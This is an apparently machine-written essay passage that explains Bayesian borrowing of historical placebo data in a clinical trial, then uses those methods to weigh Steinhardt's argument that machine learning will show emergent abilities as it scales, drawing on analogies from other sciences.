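Eight earlier trials of other drugs for the same disease had also included placebo groups, with 533 patients in all. Baeten and colleagues turned these results into a prior for the placebo response, Beta(11, 32). This prior counts as much as data from 43 patients, 11 who improved and 32 who didn't, so its *effective sample size* is 43. For the drug, the team used a prior with an effective sample size of only 1.5.

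In the new trial, 14 of 23 patients improved on the drug (the researchers left out one who had received a wrong dose), and one of six improved on placebo. Adding the six placebo patients to the 43 gives Beta(12, 37), with a mean of 24.5%, compared with 59.2% for the drug. The probability that the drug worked better than placebo was 99.8%, above the 95% threshold the researchers had set.

With a flat prior for the placebo response, the same data would have given a probability of about 96%, and the trial would still have succeeded, but only just. If one more of the six placebo patients had improved, the probability would have fallen to about 87% with the flat prior but stayed above 99% with the borrowed one. Using the earlier trials kept the result from depending on a single patient, but it required assuming that the new placebo patients were like the old ones. The new trial could hardly check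 this assumption with only six placebo patients, three of whom left before the sixth week and were counted as not having improved.

Borrowing can also let a small trial detect a smaller effect. In *Getting started with RBesT (binary)*, a guide to software for such analyses, Weber (2026) calculated how much a drug would have to raise the response rate for a trial to have an 80% chance of success. With 24 patients on the drug and six on placebo, the drug would have to add 53 percentage points without borrowing, but only 30 with it. A trial with 24 patients in each group and no borrowing would need 34 points, so the old data more than replaced 18 placebo patients.

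### Why 533 patients counted as 43

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists the eight placebo groups. The groups' numbers add up to 513, not 533.

| Earlier trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on placebo | 107 | 44 | 51 | 39 | 139 | 20 | 78 | 35 |
| Improved | 23 | 12 | 19 | 9 | 39 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
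| Share | 21% | 27% | 37% | 23% | 28% | 30% | 12% | 29% |

Each trial probably has its own placebo rate, because trials differ in their hospitals, their doctors and the patients they admit. The shares of placebo patients who improved range from 12% to 37%. If every patient had the same chance of improving, the shares would vary this widely only about one time in 18. Adding up the columns gives 127 out of 513, or 25%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 28%, but this calculation assumes that every patient did have the same chance. The new trial will also have its own rate, so the old patients provide only indirect evidence about it.

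In 2010 the statistician Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues described the method that Baeten and colleagues used. It is a hierarchical model, like the one for bags of marbles, with trials in place of bags and patients in place of marbles:

$$y_j \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \theta_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}, \qquad \theta_j \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2)$$

In trial j, y of the n placebo patients improve, and p is the trial's true placebo rate. The model uses θ, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), because a normal distribution has no limits, while a percentage must lie between 0 and 100. The model assumes that θ is normally distributed across trials with mean μ and standard deviation τ, which measures how much the trials truly differ. A computer estimates μ and τ together from the old data. The prior is the resulting prediction of θ for a new trial drawn from the same distribution.

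The old trials can't make this prediction as precise as we like. Suppose each of the J old trials had enrolled millions of patients, so that we knew every θ exactly, and suppose we also knew τ. We would still have to estimate μ from J values, and their mean has a variance of τ²/J. The new trial then differs from μ by an unknown amount of its own, with a variance of τ². The total is

$$\tau^2\left(1+\frac{1}{J}\right)$$

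The variance no longer depends on the number of patients in each old trial. More old trials reduce the second term, but nothing we learn about them can bring the variance below τ².

This limit can be turned into a number of patients. When about 25% of patients improve, a sample of n patients determines the log odds with a variance of roughly 1/(0.1875n), where 0.1875 is 0.25 × 0.75. Setting that equal to the variance for a new trial gives the effective sample size of the old ones, here for eight trials of equal size:

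| Between-trial spread (τ) | Worth of eight trials with 64 patients each | Worth of eight trials of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 513 patients | No limit |
| 0.04 | 440 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 119 |
| 0.36 | 34 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 |

Weber estimated τ at about 0.36 from the eight trials. At that value, replacing eight modest trials with eight gigantic ones would add only as much information as three more patients. So the 533 patients counted as about 43 mainly because there were only eight trials and their results disagreed, and hardly at all because the trials were small.

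The other rows matter as well, because the 95% interval for τ ran from 0.04 to 0.90. The old trials could be worth 440 patients or six, depending on the true τ. Weber averaged over this uncertainty and got a 95% interval of 11% to 46% for the placebo rate in a new trial. The secukinumab trial's prior, Beta(11, 32), gives 14% to 39%, so it was perhaps a little too narrow.

Even then, the number of patients depends on the method used to convert a distribution into a sample size. Weber's software offers three, which give 24, 38 and 95 patients for the same prior. The lowest figure comes from a Beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The highest is based only on how sharply the prior curves at its peak, so it ignores the long tails. Weber prefers the method in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019), which gives 38. This method meets the reasonable requirement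 that if a prior is equivalent to 38 patients, the result after ten new patients should be equivalent to 48 on average.

### How many cases are enough?

In practice nobody knows τ in advance. If we have measured some quantity exactly in J cases, and the cases are a fair sample from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the next case is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{J-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{J}}$$

Here x̄ is the mean of the cases and s is their observed standard deviation. The square root is the same factor as before. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. It is large when J is small because s may then be far from the true spread.

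| Number of cases | Half-width of the interval, in observed standard deviations | True spread as a multiple of the observed one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.56 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 4.97 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.14 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 1 |

For example, suppose four very large trials had placebo rates of 20%, 24%, 26% and 30%. Their mean is 25% and their standard deviation is about 4.2 points, so the interval for a fifth trial is 10% to 40%, three times as wide as the range of the four results. With ten trials and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would be 15% to 35%.

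With ten cases, the interval has lost most of the extra width caused by a small sample, and ten more cases narrow it by only about a tenth. The remaining width comes from real variation between cases. An interval can't be calculated from one case, because a single value contains no information about spread.

The table assumes normality and exchangeability, and a handful of cases can't test either. Four values can't show whether the distribution has a long tail, which would make extreme new cases more common than the interval allows. Because it assumes exchangeability, the formula also ignores any reason doctors have to expect a different result, such as knowing that the next trial will admit only very ill patients or that standards of care have changed since the old trials. The formula suits only measured amounts. For yes-or-no outcomes, the Beta distribution serves the same purpose.

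### Choosing a prior for the spread

The spread, τ, is hard to estimate because each trial supplies only one value of θ. Four trials with a thousand patients between them give only four observations of how trials differ. Each θ is also measured with sampling error, which makes τ even harder to estimate. If the old trials agree more closely than we would expect from sampling error alone, the usual estimate of τ is zero. An analyst who accepted that estimate would treat the old patients as if they had enrolled in the new trial.

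A Bayesian analysis avoids the false zero by averaging over many possible values of τ, but it needs a prior for τ, which strongly affects the result when there are few trials. In 2006 the statistician Andrew Gelman compared several priors using data from experiments in eight schools that had coached pupils for an exam. A flat prior for τ worked acceptably with all eight schools. With only three, it gave so much probability to very large values of τ that each school's results added very little to the estimates for the others. He also warned against a popular prior that people considered neutral, because its arbitrary settings strongly affected the answer whenever τ might be small. For a few groups, he recommended priors that favour moderate values of τ and decline slowly, so that large values remain possible if the data support them.

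Weber and colleagues call the choice of prior for τ crucial when there are fewer than five trials. For placebo rates between 20% and 80%, their recommended default is the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about 95% of its probability on values of τ below 2. This default is cautious because it allows for large differences between trials. If τ were 1 and the typical placebo rate 25%, individual trials could easily have rates anywhere from 4% to 70%. The choice mattered little with eight trials. When Weber halved the scale of the prior, the interval for the placebo rate in a new trial narrowed only from 11–46% to 13–44%. It might have mattered more with three or four trials.

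Other collections of trials can also supply the prior. In 2012 Rebecca Turner and colleagues measured how much results differed between trials in thousands of earlier meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials), and summarised these differences for various kinds of treatment and outcome. Someone with only three trials can then start from the spread that is usual in medicine. This spread is an overhypothesis, and the earlier meta-analyses are the other bags it was learned from. The method helps only if one can tell which earlier collections resemble the present one.

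### Counting old patients at a discount

A simpler method is to decide outright how much an old patient is worth. In a *power prior*, which Ming-Hui Chen and Joseph Ibrahim described in 2000, the statistician raises the probability of the old data, given θ, to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto P(D_{\text{old}} \mid \theta)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

Here π₀ is the prior before any of the data. With a₀ = 0 the old data are ignored, and with a₀ = 1 they count in full. For a Beta distribution, the old successes and failures are multiplied by a₀. If each placebo patient from the eight earlier trials counts as one-twelfth of a new patient, the 127 who improved become 10.6 and the 386 who didn't become 32.2. The result is almost the same as the prior in the secukinumab trial.

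The method is easy to explain, but somebody has to choose the fraction, here one-twelfth. It also ignores how the old patients were grouped into trials. If the same eight trials had been ten times as large, the old patients would count as 428 at one-twelfth each, whereas the hierarchical model with τ at 0.36 would still count them as about 36. A fixed discount is therefore safest when the data set is fixed and someone has already considered how informative it is. Some versions adjust the fraction according to how well the old data agree with the new.

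### Keeping some doubt about the old trials

All these methods assume that the new trial belongs with the old ones. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, proposed a safeguard for the case where it doesn't. The prior becomes a mixture:

$$p_{\text{robust}}(\theta) = (1-w)\,p_{\text{old}}(\theta) + w\,p_{\text{vague}}(\theta)$$

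The weight w is the probability, before the new trial starts, that the old trials are irrelevant to it. The vague part contains almost no information about the placebo rate. New results shift the odds towards whichever part predicted them better.

Suppose we give 80% to Beta(11, 32) and 20% to a flat prior, and then see six placebo patients:

| Improved, out of six | Estimate with the old-trial prior alone | Estimate with the mixture | Probability that the old trials are relevant |
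|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 90% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 32.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 32.7% | 67.4% | 18% |
| 6 | 34.7% | 86.6% | 2% |

If one of the six new placebo patients improves, the result is close to what the old trials predicted, and the mixture gives those trials slightly more weight. If all six improve, the old-trial prior alone still puts the placebo rate at 35%, because it carries as much weight as 43 patients, compared with six real ones. The mixture gives the old trials almost no weight in that case and bases its estimate mostly on the new patients.

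The middle of the table shows a weakness. When three of the six patients improve, the true rate could well be 50%, twice the historical average, yet the probability that the old trials are relevant is unchanged. Six patients are too few to reveal a moderate conflict between the new trial and the old ones. Borrowing is most needed when a trial is small, which is also when it is hardest to detect that the old trials don't apply.

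The choice of vague part matters too. For a quantity with no natural limits, someone might spread the vague part over an enormous range to seem neutral. It would then give any particular result a tiny probability, so the old data would keep most of their weight even when they had predicted badly. Anyone using this safeguard has to say which results would be plausible if the old cases were irrelevant.

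To allow for doubt about the earlier trials, Weber mixed a flat part into the prior with a weight of 20%. The eight trials then counted for as much as 27 patients instead of 38, and the drug would need to add 37 percentage points instead of 30 for an 80% chance of success. A reanalysis of the secukinumab trial with this prior still gave a 99.2% probability that the drug was better than placebo.

### The risk of approving a useless drug

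The main criticism of borrowing is that it can raise the rate of false positives. Suppose the drug does nothing, and half of all patients in the new trial would improve anyway. We would expect about 12 of the 24 patients on the drug to improve, and three of the six on placebo. But combining the placebo result with Beta(11, 32) gives an estimated placebo rate of 29%. The drug then appears to raise the improvement rate by about 20 percentage points, only because the placebo rate was lower in the old trials.

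In the 2019 preprint of their paper, Weber and colleagues calculated how often a useless drug would pass the test in such a trial.

| True response rate in both groups | False positives with the plain prior | False positives with the robust mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| 75% | 59.8% | 17.3% |

Borrowing produces few false positives when the new placebo rate matches the old ones. When the new rate is twice as high, nearly a third of useless drugs pass with the plain prior, and the mixture prior only partly solves the problem. If a smaller share of placebo patients improves than in the past, the borrowed patients make the placebo look better than it is, and the trial may miss a drug that works.

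Defenders of borrowing answer that the cases in the lower rows hardly ever happen. Weber and colleagues point out that their prior gave placebo rates above about 48% a probability of only 2.5%, so the method should be judged by how it performs at plausible rates. Critics want a guarantee that holds at any placebo rate. But Annette Kopp-Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that a trial typically can't gain power by borrowing if it must keep its false-positive rate under the same strict limit for every possible placebo rate. Borrowing typically gains power only by accepting a higher risk of false positives if the new placebo group differs from the old ones. I would side with the defenders when the old trials are numerous and well matched, and with the critics when there are only three.

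### Who picks the old trials?

The calculations so far take the eight trials as given. In 1976 Stuart Pocock proposed conditions for choosing such trials, including that the earlier patients should have received the same standard treatment, met the same entry requirements and been assessed in the same way. But researchers planning a new trial can often look up the results of the earlier ones, and they can find a defensible reason to leave out almost any of them.

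Chiam, König and Posch (2026), in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, give an example with three earlier trials, in which 15%, 20% and 25% of placebo patients improved. Someone who expects a rate of about 20% might leave out the trial with the 25% rate. The average then falls to 17.5%, and the new drug looks better by comparison. This bias appears even if all the trials are exchangeable, and Chiam and colleagues warn that even robust methods may retain part of it because they use only the selected trials.

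The eight spondylitis trials show how much selection can change the result. The four with the lowest placebo rates average 20%, and the four with the highest average 30%. Removing extreme results from both ends can do as much harm without moving the average, because it makes the trials look more uniform than they are. If someone dropped trials 3 and 7 as outliers, the other six would average 26%, close to the original 25%. But their rates would differ less than chance alone usually produces, so the usual estimate of τ would be zero, and the remaining 384 patients would seem to be worth 384 instead of a few dozen.

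In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft guidance for drug companies. Under the draft, Bayesian methods can support a trial's main conclusion, and according to the FDA's summary, its examples include borrowing from earlier trials. It also includes recommendations on how to set the criterion for success and how to evaluate a design's operating characteristics, such as its false-positive rate. The FDA expects these methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where few patients are available.

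Other guidance is stricter. Chiam and colleagues quote an international guideline that accepts outside control groups "only in limited circumstances", typically when researchers expect a large effect in a disease whose usual course is well known. They also report that a 2025 draft from the British regulator would require companies to list the outside data in advance and not change the list afterward.

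## Other sciences as a prior for machine learning

The statisticians who planned the secukinumab trial borrowed data from patients with the same disease. To decide what to expect of machine learning, Steinhardt drew on much less closely related examples: geckos, muscles, car factories and operating systems.

### Steinhardt's examples

He began with one example from each of four fields. Geckos can walk up walls because of tiny structures on their feet, each woven from many molecules of the protein keratin. Too little keratin could not form these structures. Siloles, a family of molecules, glow only when packed together, because crowding stops the internal movements that otherwise keep them from giving off light. Operating systems appeared only when computers became fast enough. Before that, each program ran for so long that people could manage the queue by hand. In economics, bands of hunter-gatherers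 could not support smiths or architects, and Ford needed a huge market before mass production was worth the investment.

Most of his other main examples came from biology. Large molecules such as proteins can take on complex shapes that small ones cannot, which is why haemoglobin carries oxygen efficiently. Chains of the protein actin form a skeleton inside the cell, and muscles combine such chains into fibres that contract. DNA has to be long because a small molecule has too few possible states to store a genome. Even a fruit fly's eye, which is barely sharp enough to detect objects, has 16,000 cells. Sharper eyes let animals do different things. For example, birds can see and avoid the patterns that some spiders put in their webs, but insects can't see them.

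He added eight looser examples, some of which he considered ambiguous. A few ants wander and starve, while a large number form a self-sustaining colony. A handful of transistors makes a radio, and thousands make a microprocessor. The others were the internet, cities, living cells, quantum computers, practising a skill, and the human brain, which may differ from other primates' brains mainly in having more neurons.

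Steinhardt made emergence his default expectation for machine learning because of these examples. He thought the four episodes mainly confirmed it, although the episodes and the examples had influenced him about equally. His summary of the series, *More Is Different for AI*, calls such changes "commonplace" in physics, biology and economics. A week after the main post, Steinhardt (2022) restated his conclusion in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, writing that he expected future systems to often acquire new abilities simply through scaling.

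Haemoglobin is one of his best examples. It has four binding sites, and once oxygen occupies one, the others bind it more readily. The effect is large. If the pressure of oxygen is 100 millimetres of mercury in the lungs and 20 in a working muscle, a carrier with a single site could release at most 38% of its capacity between those pressures, however tightly it held oxygen. With ordinary textbook values, haemoglobin releases about 65%. Biologists might disagree about whether that is a new kind of function or a better carrier.

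### The case for biology

In a companion essay, which AI Safety Fundamentals released as a recording, Steinhardt argued that findings about machine learning often survive emergent changes. To support this, he drew on biology rather than physics, because physical laws have symmetries that one should not expect in machine learning.

He thought the two fields were deeply similar. Evolution shapes organisms, and gradient descent shapes neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce the loss. People in both fields understand the parts fairly well but have a poor understanding of the whole, because the optimising process combines the parts in complicated ways. Both fields also benefited from steadily cheaper tools, computers in one and DNA sequencing in the other. He did not rely on the popular comparison between artificial and biological neurons, which he considered overdone.

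Size alone achieves little. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie points out that ten amino acids can form about 10¹³ different chains, but that not every chain is a working protein. A working protein has to fold quickly into a stable shape and do something useful. Organisms and neural networks are both shaped by a process that searches among possible arrangements and keeps the useful ones. A larger molecule or network has more possible arrangements, and some of them do things that no smaller one could, so if the search is good enough, growth will sometimes bring new functions. No such process acts on a heap of sand, so adding sand usually just makes the heap bigger.

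Steinhardt's biological examples mostly support the claim that some useful functions require large molecules, but a forecaster needs evidence that increasing size tends to produce useful functions. For example, haemoglobin has to be a large molecule to carry oxygen as well as it does, but this doesn't mean that making molecules larger tends to produce something as useful.

### Economics as the alternative

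Steinhardt also considered economics as a model for machine learning. Economists study complex systems too, but their findings are known to be hard to apply in new settings. For instance, Wu (2026) reports in an economics thesis that the advantage of black-box algorithms within one domain does not reliably extend to others.

Biologists have had more success generalizing from some organisms to others. Macmillan's textbook passage *Discoveries in biology can be generalized* explains that research on bacteria revealed the basic chemistry of all cells, including human ones, and that much of what we know about photosynthesis in green plants came from studying a single-celled alga.

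Steinhardt thought the difference came from experiments. Economists can rarely run controlled ones, while machine-learning researchers can run them even more easily than biologists or physicists can. He believed that quick, controlled experiments are the key to finding laws, and that economists would know far more general laws if they could experiment on economies as easily as researchers can on neural networks. He admitted that he could be wrong, and suggested that a good test would be whether researchers discovered robust regularities in machine learning over the next five years, ending in early 2027, and whether those regularities survived repeated phase transitions.

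The argument has two weaknesses. Easy experiments help people find laws that exist, but they don't make a system more lawful. Experiments are also easy mainly on small networks. New abilities are most likely to appear first in the largest models, and researchers usually see only one training run of each. At that scale, machine learning looks more like economics than it does in a university laboratory.

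Another explanation for biology's success is common descent. Levy and Currie argue that when biologists extrapolate from a fruit fly or another model organism, they often rely on shared ancestry. Human cells, for example, share much of their chemistry with bacteria because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Neural networks have no ancestry in common with living things, so this reason for extrapolating does not carry over from biology to machine learning. But it might apply within machine learning, where many models have nearly the same design and learn from overlapping text.

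Steinhardt found examples of emergence in both biology and economics, so the choice between them as a prior for machine learning matters less for how often to expect emergence than for what to expect afterwards. If machine learning resembles biology, findings from before an emergent change will often still hold after it, but if it resembles economics, researchers may have to start again.

### Which class, and what makes a good analogy?

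An insurer can estimate a 60-year-old man's chance of reaching 80 from the figures for men his age. If he smokes and cycles to work, the figures for smokers and for cyclists will give different answers, and he belongs to all three groups. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn described in the nineteenth century. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it is a problem for nearly every account of probability, including Bayesian ones. His answer was to treat probabilities as conditional from the start, such as the man's chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes. This makes the choice of class explicit, but it doesn't tell the insurer which class to use.

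Machine learning also belongs to many classes. It is a field that studies complex systems, a class in which Steinhardt concluded that emergence is very common. It is also a technology, and using technologies from Wikipedia, Sempere estimated that between 8% and 24% show a big discontinuity. Discontinuity and emergence are different, so the two conclusions are compatible, but someone who started from Sempere's list would be unlikely to make abrupt change the default. People often advise using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The natural candidate for machine learning is earlier increases in scale within the field, but nobody has reliable statistics for those.

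Philosophers have also tried to say when a similarity between two fields supports a conclusion. In the 1960s Mary Hesse distinguished similarities between the fields from causal connections among properties within each field. Sound resembles light, for example, in that echoes are like reflections and loudness is like brightness. In her view, such similarities support a further conclusion about light only if the matching properties of sound are causally connected to the property in question, and no essential difference between sound and light breaks that connection. Paul Bartha developed a similar test in 2010. It requires a clear link, within the familiar field, between the known similarities and the property to be carried over, and some reason to think the same kind of link could exist in the new field.

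Biology does fairly well on these tests. Natural selection links size to new functions, because a larger structure offers more possibilities and selection keeps the useful ones. Gradient descent could provide the same link in a neural network. But extra tissue uses energy, so selection tends to remove it if it does nothing, whereas engineers choose the size of a network before they know what the extra parameters will do. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) stress in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that language models have never undergone evolutionary selection for efficiency. Extra size may therefore lead to fewer new functions in a network than in an organism.

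Economics also has a plausible link to machine learning. A bigger market lets a person earn a living from a narrower trade, and perhaps a bigger network similarly lets some of its parts specialise. But training adjusts every parameter of a network to reduce one number, the loss, whereas an economy has no such shared objective. McKenzie notes that a shared objective is also missing from the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which each household moves to suit itself. No household wants a segregated city, but the city becomes segregated even if each wants only about 30% of its neighbours to be similar. In this respect machine learning is closer to biology, since natural selection shapes the cells of a body to serve the same organism.

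So Steinhardt's preference for biology is reasonable. The tests support the idea that the mechanism behind emergence in organisms could also operate in networks, but they don't show that it operates as often there as in organisms.

Such a principle can mislead when carried from one field to another. Hegel proposed a law that quantity turns into quality, using matter's changes of state as his example. Friedrich Engels promoted the law, and it later became part of the supposedly scientific case for the inevitability of revolution. The examples from physics were sound, but nobody could use them to predict when a society would change, or into what. Steinhardt claimed much less for machine learning, which makes his argument safer.

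### When more is only more

Systems in which growth brought nothing new are easy to find, though Steinhardt did not list any. An onion cell contains about five times as much DNA as a human cell, and the surplus gives the onion no obvious new ability. The simplest physical examples, from McKenzie, are volume, mass, electric charge and the number of atoms, which just add up as a system grows.

The Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet, is a more instructive case. It consists of many small magnets, each of which points up or down and tends to line up with its nearest neighbours. In a very large square grid below a certain temperature, most of them come to point the same way, and the whole grid becomes a magnet. If they form a single line instead, this order disappears at every temperature above absolute zero, however many magnets there are. The magnets are the same in both cases and respond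 only to their neighbours, so whether a large number of them behaves in this new way depends on how they are connected.

The strength of the connections can matter as well. McKenzie describes an economic model in which each person responds to both an incentive and other people's choices. If people influence one another weakly, their behaviour shifts smoothly as the incentive grows, but if the influence is strong, most of them hold out for a long time and then switch all at once. Knowing only that the population is large isn't enough to predict which will happen. To predict what a larger neural network will do, we would likewise need to know how its parts affect one another, and we can't learn that from a list of examples from other fields.

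We also can't estimate a rate from these examples, because they include no failures. Biology, physics, economics and computer science are so large that a search would almost certainly find a dozen or two examples whether the rate is low or high, as with the famous failed forecasts.

Natural selection makes biology a good analogy for machine learning, but it also makes biology's surviving examples a biased sample. Where selection has removed extra size that brought no benefit, most of the large structures that survive are ones in which size was useful. An observer would then see many cases in which more is different, even if most increases in size had achieved nothing.

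The evidence from other sciences is better arranged than the four episodes in one respect, because Steinhardt took several examples from at least some of his fields. Kemp and colleagues' model learned how uniform bags of marbles are from a similar arrangement, with several marbles from each of many bags. But Steinhardt picked only examples of emergence, which is like drawing only black marbles, so his examples can't show how uniform the fields are.

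### How the rate depends on the definition

McKenzie's review finds emergence almost everywhere across physics, chemistry, biology, economics, sociology and computer science, which seems to confirm Steinhardt's conclusion. But McKenzie offers his examples as illustrations and did not count failures either. He also defines emergence as a property that a whole system has and its individual parts lack, and his result depends on that definition.

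Other writers define emergence differently. *Emergent Properties*, a set of notes on the subject, describes a very weak sense in which even the volume of a gas is emergent, because no single molecule has it. McKenzie excludes volume because it merely adds up. Krakauer and colleagues require a new, shorter description of the system that leaves out the small details and still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense.

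The definitions classify the same cases differently. The game-board example in the table is a small network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello and seems to have formed an internal map of the board.

| Definition | Volume of a gas | Order in a magnet | Jump in a language model's score | Internal map of a game board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any property that no part has | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
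| The same, except for properties that add up (McKenzie) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A change in kind caused by greater scale (Steinhardt) | No | Yes | Yes, if the ability is really new | No, since nobody scaled it up |
| A shorter description that still predicts (Krakauer and colleagues) | Arguably, as part of a bulk theory | Yes | Not from the score alone | Possibly, but the evidence is weak |

The last definition is the strictest for language models. Krakauer and colleagues compare a jump in score to a computer program that starts working when someone adds the last missing piece, which they don't count as emergence. To establish emergence, researchers would have to look inside the network and find that it had reorganised itself. Krakauer and colleagues find a result from an image-processing network persuasive, in which the statistical pattern of the learned features changed in kind at a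 particular size. They judge the evidence incomplete for the abilities of language models, and say that nobody yet knows which tasks need only a larger model and which need a new internal structure. By their standard, the known rate of emergence in language models is close to zero, although the true rate might be high.

Their classification also cuts across Steinhardt's four fields. They group organisms, brains, economies and language models together because all absorb large amounts of structure from their surroundings. They put physical and chemical systems in another group because complex behaviour in these systems arises from simple parts following simple rules. They add that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, since someone designed them to do what they do. That casts doubt on several of Steinhardt's examples from computing, including operating systems and microprocessors.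 The classification leaves biology and economics as candidates and gives no reason to prefer either.

McKenzie's finding is also hard to use as a rate because he compares a whole with its parts, while a forecaster has to compare a large system with a somewhat smaller one. No single artificial neuron can recognise a handwritten digit, so every network that can is emergent in McKenzie's sense, including those of the 1990s. That doesn't help predict whether a network ten times as large will do anything new. In *Less is different* (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield avoids this confusion by defining emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust "relative to some comparison class". Anyone who states a rate of emergence should say which comparison class they are using.

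The rate of emergence can depend heavily on whether we count systems or increases in scale. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so going from one molecule to a litre takes about 25 tenfold increases. Suppose, for illustration, that five of these bring a new property, such as wetness or the ability to freeze. A survey of substances like water would then find emergence in 100% of them, but the chance that any particular tenfold increase brings a new property would be only 20%. Steinhardt's examples resemble the survey, while a forecast about the next generation of models requires the rate per increase.

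### Combining the episodes with the prior

If the four episodes together had a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of frequent emergence, and the other sciences independently had the same ratio, the two would raise someone's probability of frequent emergence from 50% to 90%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the ratios.

Selection would reduce each ratio, perhaps to only 1.2. Their product would then be 1.44, which raises a probability of 50% to 59%. The two lists would therefore be weak evidence, even though they look as impressive as before.

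The lists may not be independent either. The same person chose the examples in both, with the same idea of what makes an example striking and with Anderson's essay in mind. He also compiled the second list to support a conclusion he had already reached. If he tends to see emergence everywhere, that tendency affected both lists.

A simple model shows why a second list of examples is weaker evidence than the first. Suppose there is an even chance that the author would find a convincing list in any field, however rare emergence was. Otherwise, he has a 90% chance of finding one in a given field if emergence is common and a 30% chance if it is rare. The probability of seeing the first list is then 95% if emergence is common and 65% if it is rare, which multiplies the odds that it is common by 1.46. But the first list also makes it more likely that he would find examples in any field, so a second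 list, from another field, multiplies the odds by only 1.14.

| Assumption | Ratio from the four episodes | Ratio from other sciences | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair and independent lists | 3 | 3 | 90% |
| Selection weakens both lists | 1.2 | 1.2 | 59% |
| Two authors, each of whom may find examples anywhere | 1.46 | 1.46 | 68% |
| One author, who may find examples anywhere | 1.46 | 1.14 | 62% |

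Even these figures give the prior too much weight, because they treat evidence about geckos and factories as if it were evidence about machine learning. If there is a real chance that machine learning differs from the other fields, the ratio in the third column should be closer to 1.

*Emergent Behavior*, a community wiki entry, also cites complex systems in nature to support the idea that AI systems will show emergence as they grow. Steinhardt draws the same inference from the same body of evidence, so the entry doesn't strengthen the case. A better second list would come from someone with no view about AI who selected increases in scale from textbooks by a fixed rule and recorded what resulted from each.

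### Four fields as a sample

Methods for borrowing information from earlier clinical trials offer another way to judge how much this prior is worth. In this analogy, biology, physics, economics and computer science are four earlier trials, and machine learning is the new one. Each field has its own rate of emergence, and the spread between these rates limits how much we can infer from them about another field. More examples from biology would therefore help little, as would more patients in an old trial.

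Suppose someone had measured the share of tenfold increases in scale that bring a change in kind, and had found 50%, 55%, 65% and 70% in the four fields. Even with such remarkable agreement between different subjects, the formula for four exactly measured cases would give a 95% interval of about 28% to 92% for a fifth field. If the shares were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the interval would cover zero to 100%.

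The real evidence is weaker than in either invented example, because nobody has measured any of the shares. The fields also overlap, so there are fewer than four independent cases. Haemoglobin belongs to chemistry and physics as much as to biology, and machine learning is itself a branch of computer science. A careful statistician would also leave some probability that machine learning is unlike all of these fields.

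The remaining prior is very wide. Emergence in machine learning could happen occasionally or with nearly every large increase in scale. The other sciences only make it hard to believe that emergence almost never happens, because neural networks would then be an odd exception among complex systems shaped by an optimising process.

### What a default has to establish

A defender of Steinhardt could accept all this and still agree with his conclusion. Steinhardt offered emergence as a default expectation, to be used until people have something better. It doesn't specify when the next change will happen or what it will be. Its main purpose is to stop engineers from assuming that the next system will just be a better version of the last one.

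Modest evidence is enough for that purpose. Suppose a laboratory can spend $1 million to check a new model for unexpected behaviour, and missing such behaviour would cost $10 million. If the check would find the behaviour, it is worth the money whenever the chance of such behaviour is above 10%, so the laboratory doesn't need to know whether the chance is 59% or 90%. Steinhardt's evidence can be strong enough to justify the check even if it is too weak to show that emergence is frequent.

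Physics provides some further support. McKenzie points out that theorists knew the laws governing atoms and electrons, yet experimenters discovered most new states of matter, such as superconductivity, before anyone had predicted them. He advises scientists to expect surprises. He also doesn't give the total number of cases from which his list of discoveries is drawn, but the list does show that scientists can know the parts of a system well and still be surprised by how it behaves.

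Whether to use this default should depend on what someone wants to predict. A language model's loss has usually fallen smoothly with size, and a forecaster who expected it to break from the trend at every step would do worse than one who extended the curve. The default suits questions about what people will be able to do with a model, or how it might misbehave, where extending smooth curves has worked less well.

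The combined argument is sound for the existence claim, but it hardly needs the other sciences, because one genuine case in machine learning is enough. The other sciences modestly support the rate claim. They make a rate near zero implausible, which is a reason to take emergence seriously as a possibility each time systems grow, but they can't show that it happens often. They don't support the trend claim, because Steinhardt did not compare how often emergence occurred at two different times in any of the four fields, and a property can be common throughout nature without becoming more common.
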